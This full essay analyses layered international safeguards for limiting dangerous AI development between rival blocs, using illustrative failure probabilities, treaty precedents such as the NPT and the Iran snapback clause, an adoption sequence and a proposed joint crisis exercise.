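| Dangerous AI needs many chips | Fails: small sites escape the count | Weakened: fewer people know | Fails: a cheater needs few chips | Weakened: small developers fall below the thresholds | Works: warnings don't depend on a project's size |
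| Parties admit inspectors | Fails: nobody can check the records | Works: spies need no invitation | Works: licences lapse by default | Works: national officials still have access | Works: needs no inspectors |
| Governments want the agreement to last | Fails: the host ends it | Weakened: whistleblowers lose protection at home | Weakened: only a dependent bloc suffers | Weakened: a government can exempt its own project | Weakened: the other side may not answer |
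| Danger shows in tests first | Works: the limits count operations | Works: staff can still report banned training | Works: depends on the limits, not on tests | Weakened: many rules act on test results | Weakened: the first warning may be the harm itself |
| Every capable actor is inside | Weakened: records show chip sales, but inspectors can't enter | Works: spies can watch outsiders | Works: members can refuse to sell | Weakened: covers outsiders only where they do business | Weakened: an outsider may warn nobody |

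To compare combinations, suppose a working layer has a 50% chance of stopping a dangerous project or containing the harm, a layer weakened by one false assumption has a 25% chance, and a layer weakened by two has a 12.5% chance. These numbers are invented, and we assume the layers otherwise succeed or fail independently. If all five assumptions are true, about 3% of dangerous projects get past every layer. The next table shows the percentage that would get past if one or two assumptions were false. Where the row and column name the same assumption, only that one is false.

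| | Many chips | Inspectors | Lasting will | Tests | All inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many chips | 28% | 28% | 57% | 49% | 49% |
| Inspectors | | 6% | 32% | 14% | 14% |
| Lasting will | | | 32% | 43% | 43% |
| Tests | | | | 7% | 14% |
| All inside | | | | | 11% |

Losing the inspectors does little harm by itself, because the other four layers don't depend on them. Losing political will does the most harm, because it damages every layer.

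The most damaging combination is AI that takes little compute to train and a government that no longer wants the agreement. That government could train a dangerous system at a small, unregistered site. It could exempt the project from its own laws, withdraw protection from whistleblowers and ignore the incident channel. Cutting off its chip supply would have little effect, because it would need so few chips.

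The result doesn't depend much on the invented probabilities. If working layers succeeded 70% of the time and weakened ones half as often, this pair would still be the worst, at 44%. The result depends more on the judgements in the table. For example, if domestic law failed completely whenever tests missed the danger, the pair of cheap AI and misleading tests would rise from 49% to 56%, almost as bad as the worst pair.

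Dewar and colleagues normally advise planners to examine failed assumptions one at a time, because there are too many combinations to analyse. Five assumptions can fail in 31 combinations, and 20 can fail in more than a million. They allow exceptions where a particular combination clearly matters. AI agreements are a good candidate for an exception because some of their assumptions tend to fail together.

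### Repairing the worst pair

The repair for this pair of failures has to work without relying on chip counts or the other bloc's goodwill. More inspectors would not help, because the inspection layer has already failed.

Domestic defences, such as safer software in power and water systems and stockpiles of protective masks, meet both conditions. Cheap AI would weaken them by increasing the number of possible attackers, so in the worst pair this sixth layer has a 25% chance of containing the harm.

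| False assumptions | Five layers | With defences at home |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 2% |
| Lasting will | 32% | 16% |
| Many chips and tests | 49% | 37% |
| Many chips and all inside | 49% | 37% |
| Many chips and lasting will | 57% | 43% |

The repair helps, but 43% is still a bad result, and the same pair remains the worst. If the AI were far more capable than the people defending against it, the extra layer might add nothing.

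A secret reserve AI programme would also survive this pair of failures, but it could help cause one of them. Dewar and colleagues compare this problem to meeting a wild animal, where standing your ground may prevent an attack and backing away to get a head start may provoke one. A bloc that discovered its partner's reserve programme would have a reason to leave the agreement, but much less reason to object to a stockpile of masks.

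### Clauses that let the agreement adapt

The layers also need rules for what happens when an assumption starts to fail. Arms control treaties and company policies offer precedents for five kinds of clause, each with a weakness.

#### Conditional commitments

Karnofsky (2024) describes "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model's release if the safeguards aren't ready. The precedents are company policies. Mengesha notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set capability levels that call for stricter safety measures.

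Most of these commitments rely on tests to reveal danger, which is one of the assumptions that could be false. The two blocs could tie other commitments to how much computation training requires. For example, if experts from both sides reproduced a frontier model with a tenth of the operations, the limit on training runs would fall to a tenth of its previous level within 30 days.

Conditions can also weaken an agreement by loosening its rules. Mengesha points to an Anthropic proposal under which a company could lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed the threshold without them. In an agreement between rivals, such a clause would let every party lower its safeguards after a single violation. Badly chosen thresholds also cause problems, because false alarms create pressure to relax the rules and missed warnings let harm build up.

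#### Scheduled review

The members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) meet every five years to review it. They have never amended the treaty, so these conferences are their main way of adapting it, but the need for consensus weakens them. In May 2026, the conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row, largely because the United States and Iran could not agree on a sentence about Iran, as Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. The treaty stayed in force, but its members agreed on no changes and will not hold another review until 2031.

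AI would make such a delay much more harmful. Scher and colleagues propose reviews every three years and suggest that even this may be too slow. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it falls 27-fold between reviews. The blocs could agree in advance that if a review fails, the limits tighten in line with measured progress, so that a government could not keep the existing limits by blocking consensus.

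Some agreements end on a fixed date unless the parties renew them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes a five-year limit on training, during which a new organisation would work out when it would be safe to relax the limit. If the parties could not agree on the conditions for relaxing it, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This spares negotiators from defining safety before anyone knows how. But as Finke acknowledges, companies that expected the limit to end could spend the final years preparing to race. A review that keeps the limits in place by default would not give companies an end date to prepare for.

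#### Escape clauses

Many arms control treaties let a state leave if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. A state that could never leave might refuse to join, or might join and cheat. Even without the clause, a state might be able to leave, because international law sometimes lets a state out of a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members might count as such a change.

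The weakness is that each state decides for itself which events are extraordinary. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build defences against terrorists and hostile smaller states, not because Russia had broken it. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and many members still don't accept that it has left.

The length of notice required for withdrawal involves a trade-off. Finke recommends four months, about the time it took to build the fastest-built frontier data centre so far, so that members could respond if an outsider were catching up. Scher and colleagues want 12 months, to give the remaining members time to make sure the leaver can't build dangerous AI. The blocs could combine these by letting a member ask for temporarily higher limits after four months but leave only after 12. The other members would then keep their inspectors in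 the country during the dispute.

#### Automatic restoration of penalties

The Iran nuclear deal included a "snapback" clause that prevented a veto from blocking the return of United Nations sanctions. Once a party reported a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

When Britain, France and Germany used the clause in 2025, Russia, China and Iran argued that the sanctions had not returned because the three had skipped earlier steps for settling disputes. This objection matters because, as *UN Sanctions on Iran* (Sedehi, 2026) explains, the committee that oversees the sanctions works by consensus, so Russia and China can stop it from investigating violations or adding names to its list. Although the clause was written to make the penalty automatic, enforcing it still required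 cooperation.

The clause also put verification at risk. Iran moved to suspend an agreement with the IAEA after the sanctions returned, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

An AI agreement could use penalties that take effect without anyone having to act, such as chip licences that expire, but a penalty should never suspend the inspections. The agreement should also set out the whole dispute procedure in one place. The Iran deal had one procedure in its own text and a shorter one in the Security Council resolution that backed it, which let each side say it was following the rules.

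#### Duties that outlast withdrawal

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal. A state that is at war when the notice runs out remains bound until the war ends. The clause is meant to stop governments from leaving when they are most tempted to, but it is untested. No state has tried to leave, and no state with nuclear weapons has joined.

The weakness is enforcement. North Korea continued its nuclear programme despite the sanctions that followed its first test in 2006. Scher and colleagues' draft requires a leaving country to surrender or disable its large groups of chips, which would be just as hard to enforce, and they found no close precedent for this requirement. They suggest that the parties make arrangements before anyone wants to leave, such as putting important data centres in third countries, which could seize them. That works only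 while dangerous AI needs large data centres, and few governments would want their hospitals or armies to depend on computers abroad.

### The order of adoption

Even if the blocs mistrust each other, each can start alone on defences at home, national intelligence and laws for its own companies. Whistleblower programmes and interviews also need relatively little preparation, according to Baker and colleagues.

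An incident channel needs the other side's agreement but not much trust. Washington and Beijing discussed an alert system in September 2026 despite American accusations that China was stealing AI technology (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). They didn't need a shared vocabulary either. The White House announced a channel for "SI incidents" and the Chinese government one for "AI incidents" (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). But on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still describing the channel as a plan (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*).

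Other measures have to wait for earlier ones:

1. Once the channel works, the blocs can declare their large data centres, give notice of big training runs and let each other inspect a few volunteer sites.
2. When those trials show that inspectors can catch staged violations, the blocs can agree on binding limits. The clauses on review, withdrawal and penalties have to enter into force at the same time, because a government that already wants to leave won't agree to them.
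3. Conditional access to chips comes last, since a supplier needs reliable evidence of compliance before it can fairly withhold anything.

Research on the chip-based layers is an exception to this order. By the timing test, it should begin as early as the incident channel, because the layers aren't ready for use. If the blocs waited for trust before starting the research, they would then have to wait for the technology.

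When the limits take effect, monitoring has to start with the largest groups of chips, because they could exceed the training limit soonest. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a group of 1,000 H100 chips would need about 12 days to exceed the limit, so its owner must register it by day 10. A group of 100 would need 117 days, so its owner has until day 100. A group of 100,000 could exceed the limit in under three hours, so inspectors would have to be in the largest data centres before the ban began.

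### What a joint exercise should test

A joint exercise can test whether the layers work together before a real failure. Dewar and colleagues recommend starting from a detailed imaginary world in which an assumption has already failed. At one three-day Army workshop, participants planned for a future in which the United States no longer played the main role in keeping global stability. They had to decide what the Army should do in that future, even if they thought it unlikely.

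The two blocs could begin with their worst pair. In the scenario, a laboratory in one bloc has trained a dangerous system on a few hundred chips, and that bloc's new government is threatening to leave the agreement. Mengesha argues that organisations should disclose how they would decide what to do as well as what would trigger a decision. Each bloc could therefore write down its planned response beforehand and compare it with what its officials actually did. The exercise should answer several practical questions:

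- How long does it take for someone with authority to answer the incident channel at night?
- Do both blocs agree that the evidence has reached the trigger?
- If chip licences lapse, do hospitals that use the chips keep running?
- Do officials check a forged alarm before they act on it?

At some point, the organisers should cut the incident channel without warning the participants. Each bloc would then have to carry out its emergency plans without knowing what the other was doing.
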